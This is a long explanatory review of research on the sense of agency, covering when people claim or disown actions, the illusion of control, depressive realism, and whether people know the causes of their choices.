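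Nagai and colleagues looked for the best moment to stimulate the muscle with a current. Participants held down a switch, then lifted a finger and pressed again as quickly as they could. Without the current, they pressed again 123 milliseconds after lifting the finger, on average. In an experiment with 17 people, the current arrived between 0 and 100 milliseconds after the finger lifted, and only the two earliest timings, 0 and 20 milliseconds, made the press significantly faster. A current that starts at 20 milliseconds can't save much more than 100 milliseconds, and it must save less in practice because the muscle takes time to contract.

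Participants then rated how strongly they believed that they had caused the press, from 1 to 7. When the current contributed to the press, it felt only partly like their own, with a median rating between 4 and 5 at every timing except 0 milliseconds, where it was 3. These ratings were clearly lower than when participants felt a harmless tingle that didn't move the finger, but clearly higher than when the current bent a finger they were keeping still.

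In a final experiment, ten men pressed the switch in response to a light, with the current arriving 20 milliseconds after the finger lifted. They pressed faster than with the tingle, and their ratings were not significantly lower. Nagai and colleagues conclude that the current preserved the sense of agency. But ten people are too few to rule out a moderate drop, and the larger experiment had found one at the same timing. The choice of 20 milliseconds is also doubtful. The researchers chose it because only that timing significantly shifted the perceived time of the press, which they took as a sign of agency. The shift was 23 milliseconds, the same as with the tingle, where it was not significant only because people's answers varied more.

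Veillette used a computer procedure that kept adjusting the timing of the electrical current for each participant to control how often they said they had caused the movement. The current consistently moved the muscle before participants did, yet they reliably claimed to have caused some of these movements. The brain's early response to the current predicted which movements they would claim. Because the procedure controlled how often participants claimed movements, that rate can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is in everyday life.

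These claims may not be wholly mistaken. Veillette points out that a participant's judgment can differ from the experimenter's definition of the truth without her experience being incorrect. She meant to move, and if the current had failed, she would have made the same movement a moment later. Although she is wrong about what moved her finger at that instant, she is right that she was in the process of moving it.

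### What makes people claim a movement

The over-attributions in these experiments mostly meet Wegner and Wheatley's three conditions: a matching intention or thought, close timing and no other apparent cause. Timing mattered in both of Wegner's experiments. A word 30 seconds before a stop, or an instruction 3 seconds after a movement, had little or no effect. The other two conditions help explain why some of these mistakes are much stronger than others.

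| Case | Matching intention or thought? | Other cause in view? | How far people claimed the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter's hand in Nielson's box | Yes | No | They took it for their own hand |
| Current that speeds up a press | Yes | Partly, as they could feel the current | Usually 4 to 5 out of 7 |
| Shared cursor, word 5 seconds before | Yes | Yes, the partner | 60 out of 100 |
| Borrowed arms, matching instructions | Yes | Yes, they knew the arms weren't theirs | 1.7 to 3.4 out of 7 |
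| Current that bends a resting finger | No | Yes, the current | Less than for any press they helped to make |

The scales differ, so the table gives only a rough order. But people were most clearly mistaken when the other cause was completely hidden, and they were most reluctant to claim a movement when they had not intended to make one.

Experimenters needed mirrors, smocks and finely timed currents to produce these mistakes, but Veillette expects new technology to create more of them. Some speech devices for paralysed people use a language model to fill in what they can't decode from the user's brain, so a device could produce words that the user never intended but accepts as her own.

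## When do people disown actions they did perform?

People tend to disown their own movements when it seems that something else could have caused them, even if it didn't. They claimed other people's movements as their own most readily when they couldn't see the real cause.

### Pushing a table without knowing it

In 1853 table-turning was popular in Britain. People sat with their hands on a table and waited for it to move, which it often did. They attributed the movement to electricity, magnetism, the rotation of the earth or the devil. The physicist Michael Faraday suspected that they were pushing the table themselves. His letter *Faraday to the Editor of the Times* explains how he tested this.

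He put a card under the sitter's hands that could slide over the table top, and attached it to a light lever that pivoted on the table. The lever's long arm served as a pointer. Suppose the sitter wanted the table to go left:

- If the table moved first and carried her hands along, the pointer would swing left.
- If her hands pushed left before the table moved, the pointer would swing right.
- If nothing moved, the pointer would stay still.

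When sitters couldn't see the pointer, it wavered. Even when the table stayed put, their hands were pushing it the way they wanted it to go, though they believed they were pressing straight down. When they could see the pointer, it stayed steady and the table stopped turning. They kept wishing for the table to move until they were worn out, but it stayed still.

Faraday thought the sitters' pushing was almost involuntary. But they stopped as soon as they could see what they were doing, so they could control it. Their mistake is therefore a clearer case of under-attribution than Mrs GP's, since she couldn't simply stop her hand.

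The Ouija board works in much the same way. According to *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory*, its pointer amplifies the players' tiny ideomotor movements. In an ideomotor movement, the idea of the movement triggers it without a conscious intention.

People can disown an action even when they act alone, as dowsers do when they search for underground water with a forked stick. Wegner and Wheatley cite observations by Vogt and Hyman (1959) that a dowser typically moves the wrists slightly together or apart, which can make the stick's point swing sharply up or down. The swing is hard to predict from the hand's movement, as with the weight on a chain, so dowsers conclude that something else is guiding the stick.

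### Whose words are they?

Some people have produced whole sentences and attributed them to someone else. In facilitated communication, a technique devised by the teacher Rosemary Crossley, a facilitator steadies the hand of a client who is typing and whose speech is limited by autism, cerebral palsy or another condition. Clients who had never spoken a word seemed to write long reports. Facilitators were told not to influence the typing, and hundreds have reported that the words came from the client.

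Researchers tested this by giving the facilitator and the client different information. *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) describes an experiment by Wheeler and colleagues (1993) in which facilitators and clients heard separate questions through headphones. The typed answers fitted the facilitators' questions. In other tests, clients saw an object while the facilitator was away but could not describe it when the two typed together afterwards.

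*Facilitated communication and authorship*, a systematic review, concluded that the facilitators write the messages. In *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues searched for later experiments on authorship and found none. They note that at least 19 professional and advocacy organizations had warned against the technique, whose known harms include false allegations of sexual abuse.

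In some newer versions, the facilitator holds up a letter board instead of the person's hand. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that a forthcoming review found 5,856 studies mentioning these methods, but no adequate test of who composes the messages. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal, who defends the methods, replies that the review unfairly excluded other evidence, such as eye-tracking. Some advocates also say that tests that hide information from the facilitator are unethical, and that they make spellers anxious and more likely to fail. Anxiety could explain some failures, but not why clients in the older experiments typed correct answers to questions that only the facilitator had heard. It is unclear how often facilitators using the newer methods mistake their own messages for the speller's.

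### Answering for a partner who heard nothing

Wegner and colleagues wanted to know why facilitators don't recognize their own contribution. They first asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random, which should have made about half the answers correct. The students got 54 per cent of the hard questions right, but 82 per cent of easy ones such as whether a triangle has three sides.

In a second experiment, some students could win $50 for giving the most random answers. They were right 64 per cent of the time but thought they had been right only 52 per cent. Students without the incentive were right 60 per cent of the time and thought they had been right 57 per cent. The prize seems to have made students more confident that they were answering randomly but no better at it, so they were overestimating their control over their answers.

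The next experiment added a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Each student put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and the partner rested two fingers on top. The experimenters said the student and partner would both hear the questions. They asked the student to sense the partner's unconscious finger movements and press whichever key the partner wanted. In fact, the partner heard only question numbers and prompts to answer.

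The 19 students answered 87 per cent of the easy questions correctly, so they were evidently using their own knowledge. Yet when they divided the influence on the answers between themselves and the partner, they gave the partner 36 per cent on average. Wegner and Wheatley's earlier summary of this work gave 37 per cent. Every student gave the partner some of the influence, and six gave the partner more than half.

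Two further experiments varied what the students believed and whether the partner touched them.

| Condition | Easy questions answered correctly | Influence credited to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction saying that facilitated communication works | 87% | 36% |
| Film in favour of facilitated communication | 82% across both film groups | 41% |
| Film debunking it | 82% across both film groups | 24% |
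| Partner's fingers on the student's | 92% | 43% |
| Partner nearby but not touching | 94% | 32% |

The films changed how much credit the 66 students who saw them gave to their partners, but not how accurately the students answered. Students who had seen the favourable film were also more likely to say they had felt a pulse from the partner's finger just before they responded. Belief apparently altered what they thought they had felt as well as whom they credited. The effect of touch was less certain, because a difference of that size could fairly easily have arisen by chance.

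The debunking film did not remove the error, perhaps because the experimenters then told those students that the method might still work on people without disabilities. The scale also exaggerates the error, because the correct answer was zero, at the end of the scale, so any uncertainty could only push the average up. Every answer was the student's own, so the experiment can't show whether students would have given more credit to a partner who really was pressing.

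### Does believing in a partner suffice?

Participants in *ERP correlates of agency processing in joint action* (Hughes and Gooding, 2025) sat facing an experimenter, who sometimes moved the wooden pointer they both held. A computer mouse was hidden inside the pointer, and moving it shifted a pattern of light and dark rings on their screens. Each trial ended after seven seconds, and a tone sounded if the centre of the screen was over a light ring. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how far they, rather than their partner, were responsible for whether the tone played. The analysis covered 46 people.

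| What participants thought was happening | Who actually moved the pointer | Responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| They were moving it alone | The participant | Highest |
| They were holding it passively | The experimenter | Lowest |
| They were moving it together | Both, then the participant alone for the last three seconds | In between |
| The experimenters had said they were moving it together | The participant throughout | As high as when moving it alone |

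The comparison in the last row was meant to isolate the effect of belief. Participants moved the pointer alone in a block of trials that the experimenters had described as joint, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those they gave when they knew they were alone. But Hughes and Gooding think participants could tell that nobody else was pushing. If so, they never held the false belief, and the result can't show what effect it would have. It does show that telling people they have a partner isn't enough to change their ratings when they can feel that they are moving the pointer alone.

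On the trials that really were joint, the experimenter nudged the pointer slightly and then let go. Participants controlled the final movements, which decided whether the tone played, but still claimed less responsibility than when they acted alone. That looks like mild under-attribution, although the earlier nudges could have affected where the pointer ended up. The nudges also gave participants a reason to believe the partner was contributing, so this comparison can't separate the effect of that belief from the effect of the nudges themselves. The two films in Wegner and colleagues' experiment provide better evidence about belief, because the partner's fingers were in the same place whichever film the students had seen.

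Belief can also change how people experience their own mental images. In *Induced feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations in healthy subjects*, Eckstein, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022) asked 60 healthy people to picture objects such as a balloon while receiving a very weak electric current through the scalp, holding eye contact with a stranger in a white coat or feeling the stranger's hand on theirs. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the outside influence on their images at 3.43 when told that someone was trying to influence them, 2.18 when told that nobody was, and 1.61 when there was no current or stranger.

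On other trials, participants had to guess whether anyone was trying to influence them. They guessed no better than chance, but they reported much more influence when they guessed that someone was trying (4.01 versus 2.33). Eckstein and colleagues caution that they measured felt influence, not the sense of agency. A person can feel that somebody nudged her towards an image and still feel that she produced it.

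### What patients lose

Some patients disown their thoughts or movements even though nobody has suggested another cause. Delusions of control, which are common in schizophrenia, can concern thoughts and feelings as well as movements. In thought insertion, a person believes that somebody else has put a thought into her mind. Milder experiences of this kind are rare in people without a psychotic illness. Eckstein and colleagues cite an international survey of 31,261 people in which 0.4 per cent had ever experienced thought insertion or withdrawal, and 0.3 per cent mind control or passivity.

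Wegner and Wheatley suggest that these patients lack a clear representation of what they are about to do or think. They cite Frith and Done (1989), who found that patients with such experiences were worse than other patients with schizophrenia at correcting their errors in a video game when they could not see their movements. A thought can also arrive without preview. In their example, a person talking about the weather suddenly thinks "Eat the wax fruit." The thought fits nothing she meant to think about, so she concludes that it came from someone else.

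Some people say that they didn't choose a thought and that another agent produced it. On Strawson's view, the first claim is right and the second is mistaken. Other people have stray thoughts too, but usually just find them odd.

Patients with alien hand syndrome, such as Mrs GP with her anarchic hand, lose control of a limb but know that it belongs to them. Wegner and Wheatley describe a patient of Banks and colleagues (1989) whose left hand picked at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept, so she went to bed with the arm tied. She never denied that the hand was hers and, unlike a patient with thought insertion, didn't need to believe in an intruder. Her claim that she wasn't directing the hand may well have been true.

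Functional movement disorders are harder to judge. Patients have tremors, spasms or other abnormal movements that look deliberate, but they say they can't control them. Edwards, Fotopoulou and Pareés (2013), in *Neurobiology of functional (psychogenic) movement disorders*, explain that these movements depend on attention. If a doctor distracts the patient, a functional tremor typically shrinks or disappears. If the doctor holds the shaking limb still, the tremor often spreads to another part of the body.

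Other evidence suggests that the patients aren't pretending. On one reaction-time task, patients were about 40 milliseconds slower when they could plan a movement in advance, a much smaller impairment than in people who fake poor performance. Brain scans also showed less activity in the right temporoparietal junction during patients' usual tremor than when they imitated it on purpose. This area is thought to help separate self-produced sensations from external ones.

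Edwards and colleagues propose that a strong expectation of a symptom, combined with attention to the body, produces a movement without the usual feeling of willing it. If they are right, the movement comes from the patient's own expectations, but she can't stop it by deciding to. She may be right that she can't control it even if she is wrong about its source. She can also be wrong about how often it happens. Patients with functional tremor who wore a motion sensor for five days had about 30 minutes of tremor a day but reported having it for 80 to 90 per cent of their waking hours. Patients with other kinds of tremor also overestimated, but by much less.

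### Hypnosis and orders

When a hypnotist says "Your arm is rising," people's arms often do rise, and they commonly report that they did not will it. They can attribute the movement to the hypnotist's words instead of their own thoughts. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that each instruction people follow makes the hypnotist's words look more like the cause of their movements, until their own thoughts seem only to repeat those words.

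These reports are hard to interpret. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that people's explicit judgments of agency may reflect what they think the experimenter expects. A hypnotist suggests both a movement, such as raising an arm, and the feeling that it happens by itself, so someone who reports the feeling may only be following instructions. The hypnotist's words are also a real cause of the movement, unlike Faraday's spirits, so a person who says the words made her arm rise is wrong only if she denies that she raised it.

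People who obey orders also have a real outside cause to point to. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether people would obey orders to give someone painful shocks. He proposed that obedience involves an "agentic shift", in which people come to see their actions as somebody else's doing. Caspar and colleagues (2016) tested a version of this idea with real but tolerable shocks. Pairs of participants took turns as agent and victim. The agents either chose freely whether to give a shock or followed the experimenter's orders, and they judged the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone. The interval seemed longer under orders, which implies weaker intentional binding.

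Since participants swapped roles, agents might have been thinking about shocks they had received or expected to receive. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action and results* removed this complication by using participants only as agents, and found the same lengthening. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, asked whether the sense of agency passes to the person in command. The sense of agency fell in both the agents who received orders and the commanders who gave them, so it doesn't simply move from one person to the other.

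Binding is a doubtful measure of agency, so direct reports are useful. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, participants who chose freely whether to shock a stranger said they felt more in control than those who acted under orders. But people under orders do have less control over what happens, so a lower rating can be accurate. They would be under-attributing only if they denied pressing the key or said they couldn't have refused. The size of the effect varies from person to person. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* suggests that people who keep their sense of agency under coercion may be less likely to obey harmful orders, though there was too little disobedience in the experiment behind it to test this.

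### What turns claiming into disowning

Healthy people go from claiming actions they didn't perform to disowning ones they did when another cause seems plausible. In Nielson's mirror box, people saw no sign of the experimenter and took the experimenter's hand for their own. Facilitators and table-turners moved things themselves, but believed that a client or an unseen force could have done it. Both errors come from the same habit of crediting the most likely cause people know of.

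People keep some of the credit for an action even when there is a rival cause. In I Spy, students took about half the credit for stops that their partner had forced. In Wegner and colleagues' experiment with the silent partner, students gave themselves about 64 per cent of the influence over answers that were entirely their own. The results are only roughly comparable because the questions differed, but in both experiments students seem to have split the credit because they couldn't tell who had done what.

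The evidence on patients fits this pattern less well. People with delusions of control seem to lose some of the normal signs of having acted before they attribute the action to someone else. The other cause may be their explanation for a strange experience they already had, not the source of it.

These cases show that people don't always overstate their role in what happens, but they don't show that people generally underestimate their control. Faraday's sitters thought they were pressing straight down, and facilitators thought they were keeping their own knowledge out of the typing. Both groups attributed their own actions to another source because they overestimated their ability to avoid influencing the result.

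## How much control do people claim over thoughts, impulses and outcomes?

Faraday's sitters believed they could rest their hands on a table without pushing it. People hold similar beliefs about which thoughts they can keep out of their minds, which temptations they can resist and which events they can influence. Testing whether they overestimate their control requires measuring both how much they have and how much they think they have. Some of the best-known experiments measure only one.

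### Wandering minds and white bears

Metzinger's argument that people rarely govern their own thinking depends on how often their minds wander. In *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010), Killingsworth and Gilbert used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. They said yes 46.9 per cent of the time. Kane and colleagues (2007) contacted 124 students eight times a day for a week and got a lower figure, 30 per cent.

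People also miss some of their own mind-wandering. Schooler and colleagues asked students to read a novel and press a key whenever they noticed their attention drifting. The experimenters also interrupted the students at random, and in more than a tenth of these interruptions, the student had been drifting without noticing. These students had temporarily lost control of their attention, but they hadn't claimed to have it. They would be overestimating their control only if they said they had been following the story or had chosen to think about something else.

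In 1987 Wegner and three colleagues asked students to spend five minutes saying whatever came into their heads while trying not to think of a white bear. Students rang a bell whenever they thought of one, which they did more than once a minute on average. When the experimenters then told them to think of the bear, they thought of it more often than students who hadn't first tried to suppress it. This rebound was weaker when students had a red Volkswagen to think about instead.

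Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) later pooled the controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound after thought suppression. A meta-analysis by Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) also found a rebound. While people were still suppressing a thought, however, doing so backfired only if another task was competing for their attention.

People therefore have some control over unwanted thoughts, though less than they might like. It is harder to say whether they overestimate that control, because Wegner's students made no predictions about how often they would fail, and they accurately reported a failure each time they rang the bell.

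### Resisting temptation

*The Restraint Bias* (Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2009) reports four studies of how people judge their ability to control impulses such as hunger and drug cravings, and compares people's confidence in their self-restraint with what they went on to do. It concludes that people overestimate their self-restraint and so expose themselves to too much temptation.

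Researchers told some smokers that they had high self-control and others that they had low self-control, then let them choose how much temptation to face while watching a film. Those who believed they had high self-control typically chose to hold a cigarette, and Scientific American reports that they smoked three times as often as the others. The study shows that an inflated belief in one's self-control can do harm, but not that smokers hold such a belief without being told they have high self-control.

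Another study looked at the beliefs people already had about their impulse control. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers recruited 55 people from a stop-smoking programme who had gone at least three weeks without a cigarette. Those who rated their impulse control highly made less effort to avoid temptations such as the company of smokers, and they were more likely to have relapsed four months later.

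Fifty-five people is a small sample, and relapse depends on how much temptation people meet as well as how well they resist it. Suppose one woman smokes at the last of twenty parties, while another stays at home and never smokes. The first resisted nineteen times, so she may have been right that her restraint was strong and overestimated only how much temptation it could withstand. The second may have stayed at home because she underestimated her restraint, in which case neither she nor the researchers would find out, because she never tested it.

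### Dice, lottery tickets and hexes

People can also claim control over events that don't depend on them. Moore recounts how the sociologist Henslin spent several weeks in the 1960s with St. Louis cab drivers who played craps, a dice game. The drivers threw the dice harder when they needed a high number and more gently when they needed a low one.

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer named this kind of mistake the illusion of control. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe her most famous experiment, in which office workers paid $1 for lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and the experimenter gave each of 26 others a card matched to one that somebody had chosen. The experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who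 had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 for it on average, while the others wanted $1.96.

A high price doesn't prove that the owner expects to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that people may have liked the player they picked, or dreaded the regret of selling a ticket that then won. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choosing makes people feel more likely to succeed. In one, 794 people chose or received three numbers from 1 to 6, and won if one of theirs was randomly drawn. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who had chosen their numbers rated their chances at 5.49, and the others at 5.45. In another experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Choosing did raise people's confidence when it improved their chances.

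Klusowski and colleagues also noticed that choice can appear to create an illusion of control when it doesn't. Suppose 30 of every 100 people believe the middle one of three tickets is lucky. If people choose their tickets, all 30 take the middle one and feel confident. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about 10 of those 30 get it. The choosers will be more confident on average, even though choosing hasn't changed anyone's beliefs about the tickets.

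Their last experiment tested this with three boxes, one of which held a $1 prize. The experimenters told everyone that each box was equally likely to hold the prize, then asked them for each box's probability. Monson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,064 people.

| When people gave their estimates | Gave unequal chances (Klusowski and colleagues) | Gave unequal chances (Monson and colleagues) |
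|---|---|---|
| After choosing a box | 19% | 22.0% |
| After receiving a random box | 36% | 22.2% |
| Before anyone selected a box | 24% | 20.7% |

About a fifth of the people in the larger experiment were wrong about the odds, but choosing a box made no difference to how common the error was. It was more common among people who believed in fate, horoscopes and unlucky numbers. If they thought that fate favoured one box, they were attributing the outcome to an outside force rather than to themselves.

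*Click’n’Roll*, an economics experiment that let some players control how a risky game was resolved, also found no illusion of control. A different version of the illusion has survived a replication. Langer and Roth had people predict coin tosses and arranged the results so that some won more often at the start. Those people later rated themselves as better at predicting. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists their replication as successful, though with a smaller effect than expected. Early wins give people some evidence of skill, though it is misleading, while picking a ticket gives them none.

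Thinking about an event beforehand can also make people feel responsible for it. In *Everyday magical powers* (2006), Pronin and colleagues had participants place a voodoo hex on another person. Participants were more likely to believe they had harmed their victim if the experimenters had first led them to think ill of that person. In a second study, people watching someone shoot basketballs were more likely to think they had helped him succeed if they had first pictured him doing well. These results fit Wegner and Wheatley's theory, since the thought came before the result and matched it. Vanity alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, because observers who knew what the spectators had pictured also credited them with influence, and the effect occurred even when people didn't want the outcome they had imagined.

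In all these studies, people had no control over the result, so they could overestimate their control but not underestimate it.

### A button and a light

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson avoided this limitation in 1979 by giving some of their participants real control. In each round, a student either pressed a button or left it alone, and a green light either came on or stayed off. Afterwards she estimated how much control she had over the light. The correct answer depends on how much difference pressing makes:

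ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

Here P(light | press) is the share of rounds with a press in which the light came on, and P(light | no press) is the share of rounds without a press in which it came on. ΔP is 1 if the light comes on every time she presses and never otherwise, and 0 if pressing makes no difference. A negative ΔP means she has some power to keep the light off by pressing.

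Suppose a student plays 40 rounds and presses in half of them.

| | Light on | Light off | Share of rounds with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Did not press | 15 | 5 | 75% |

ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so she has no control. But the light has come on after 15 of her 20 presses, which can easily feel like success. To judge correctly, she has to give equal weight to the 15 times it came on when she did not press. If it had come on in only 5 of the 20 rounds when she did not press, ΔP would have been 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, but her experience of pressing would have been the same.

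If the light comes on in 25 per cent of rounds whether or not she presses, ΔP is also 0, but her presses coincide with the light less often. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports that people's estimates of their control are closer to zero in this case. It also notes that people can detect quite small changes in ΔP, so their estimates respond to real control as well as to coincidences.

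Pressing too often also makes the task harder. A student who presses in 36 of the 40 rounds will see the light follow about 27 presses but have only four rounds without a press for comparison. People who want the light to come on may press nearly every time, and so learn little about what happens when they don't.

In Alloy and Abramson's experiments, students who were not depressed overestimated their control over a light when it came on often or when they wanted it to come on. But they underestimated their control when their actions produced an outcome they didn't want. Depressed students were surprisingly accurate. These results led to the theory that depressed people see their lack of control more clearly than others do, known as depressive realism.

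### Are depressed people better judges?

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tested the theory of depressive realism again with 246 online workers and 134 students. According to Disabled World's *Depressive Realism* (2022), participants played 40 rounds with a button and a light bulb. Some participants had a degree of control over the light. The others had none, and saw it come on in either a quarter or three quarters of the rounds. People with more depressive symptoms did not judge their control more accurately in either sample. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms overestimated their control, contrary to the theory, though anxiety may explain this better than depression.

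Alloy told Jordan News that the team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the weakest findings, and that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions. Other results are mixed. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people with few depressive symptoms rated their control at 14.9 on average when the correct rating was 0, while people with more symptoms rated it at 1.2. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* cites a meta-analysis that found an overall effect of only 0.07 standard deviations.

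Even when depressed people claim less control, they may not be better judges of it. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) found that depressed patients were less likely than other people to overestimate their control when they had none, but underestimated it when they had some. This looks like a bias towards claiming little control, which is accurate only when they have little or none. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* suggests another explanation, that depressed people press the button less often and so see fewer coincidences between pressing it and the outcome.

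### Little control and a lot of control

*Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) tested whether people overestimate their control when they have a lot of it as well as when they have none. Across three studies, it found that people underestimated their control when they had a lot. It concluded that earlier researchers had created a false impression of a general bias by concentrating on situations with little control. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes an experiment in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0, 15, 85 or 100 per cent of the time. People overestimated their control at 0 and 15 per cent, underestimated it at 85 per cent, and were accurate at 100 per cent.

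These data call for some caution because in 2023 other researchers alleged that several of Gino's papers on different subjects contained fabricated data, which Gino has denied. Gino's co-author, the psychologist Don Moore, states on the Many Co-Authors page *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had access to the raw data. But the finding doesn't depend on Gino's data. Moore reports that he and others have directly replicated the second study, with largely the same results. An independent thesis by Cobbs also found that, across its tasks, people overestimated their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

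Poor information is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a person can't tell very well how much control she has. Before she sees any evidence, her best guess is 50 per cent. If the evidence and the guess are equally reliable, the weighting rule that Moore and Fletcher borrowed from research on perception gives each a weight of 0.5. Her average estimate is then half the true figure plus half of 50:

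estimate = 25 + 0.5 × true control

| True control | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | +25 |
| 15 | 32.5 | +17.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 85 | 67.5 | −17.5 |
| 100 | 75 | −25 |

This person has no preference for claiming control, yet she would overestimate her control by 25 points in an experiment that used only lottery tickets and underestimate it by 25 points in one that used only a working light switch.

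The ends of the scale have a similar effect even without the initial guess. Suppose half the people in an experiment form an impression 20 points too high and half form one 20 points too low. If they have no control, the first group says 20 and the second says 0, because the scale goes no lower, so the average is 10. If they have full control, the average is 90 for the same reason.

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy base a theory of overconfidence and underconfidence on the same idea, that people often have imperfect information. But noise doesn't explain everything about judgments of control. The rule predicts an estimate of 75 when people have full control, whereas people in the mouse experiment were accurate. Perhaps little doubt is possible when every click works, but it isn't obvious why a mouse that never works should be harder to judge. People's wishes also affect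 their judgments. In Cobbs's study, people working for rewards took more responsibility for their performance than people facing punishments did for a comparable one.

Noise can also lead to a real bias. Gossner and Steiner show mathematically that when a mind can't avoid losing some information, its best way of perceiving the world can include an illusion of control, under certain further conditions. Their result shows how the bias could arise but doesn't test whether people have it.

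### What would a general bias look like?

A general bias would raise people's estimates at every level of control. If it added 10 points, the rule would become 35 + 0.5 × true control. People would still underestimate full control, rating it 85, but they would be right when true control was 70 instead of 50. The slope of the line corresponds roughly to sensitivity and its height to bias. Researchers need several levels of control to measure both, because at zero control the unbiased person says 25, the biased one says 35, and both seem to have an illusion of control.

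Even a crossing point of 70 might be reasonable. If most things a person does succeed about 70 per cent of the time, 70 is a sensible guess when she is unsure. Her guess may also depend on her general outlook. In *Do Locus of Control and Big Five Personality Traits Account for Individual Differences* (Carstensen, Jacquet and colleagues, 2026), hundreds of people played a computer game in which they moved a box to catch falling stars. The game sometimes disturbed the box's movements and sometimes secretly made the stars easier to catch. Players' reports of control were related to whether they believed that they themselves, powerful people or chance determined what happened in their lives.

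Whether people overestimate or underestimate their control on average also depends on the situations they are in. Under the original rule, a person who has 30 per cent control on average will estimate 40, and one who has 70 per cent will estimate 60. The first overestimates overall and the second underestimates, although both judge in the same way. Most experiments on the illusion of control have used lotteries, dice and other random events that people cannot control. In everyday life, people also do things that nearly always work, such as turning on taps, opening doors and typing messages. A phone app like Killingsworth and Gilbert's could ask people at random moments how much control they have over what is happening, but researchers would still need to find out how much control those people really had.

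## Do people know what caused their choices?

A shopper who picks one pair of stockings out of four controls her choice, but she can still be wrong about why she made it. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. They held that people who explain a choice are usually working out a likely reason, even when they seem to themselves to be remembering the real one.

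### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson posed as market researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

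The researchers had found this effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers passed over the first items they saw because they were used to looking around before settling on anything.

In another experiment, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had lowered at least one rating. Unlike the shoppers, who missed a real influence and gave their own judgment too much credit for the choice, these students gave theirs too little, because they blamed the saw for opinions they would have held anyway.

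In one study, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. When explaining their answers, students hardly ever mentioned the pairs. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by the number the pairs had probably influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244 per cent depending on the answer, so students sometimes missed the influence completely and sometimes greatly exaggerated it.

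It is hard to tell which students were wrong. If 20 students in 100 say "Tide" after learning the pairs, and 10 in 100 say it without them, then about 10 of the 20 would have said it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may be the right explanation for those 10.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to misjudge their reasons, so their results can't show how often people do so in everyday life. But their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

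### Why it matters that observers give the same reasons

If people could see what caused their judgments, they should explain those judgments better than someone who has only heard about the situation. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application and rate the applicant. They varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether it mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Comparing the ratings with and without each factor showed how much it had affected them.

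The readers then said how much each detail had influenced them. People who had not seen the file guessed how much each detail would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much the reader likes her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
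| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The last three rows are the most revealing because the readers and the observers made similar mistakes, even though the observers had no judgments of their own to look back on. Two students who both get an exam question right may each have known the answer, but if they make the same unusual mistakes, they probably used the same source. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on common beliefs about what makes people like someone or find her sympathetic.

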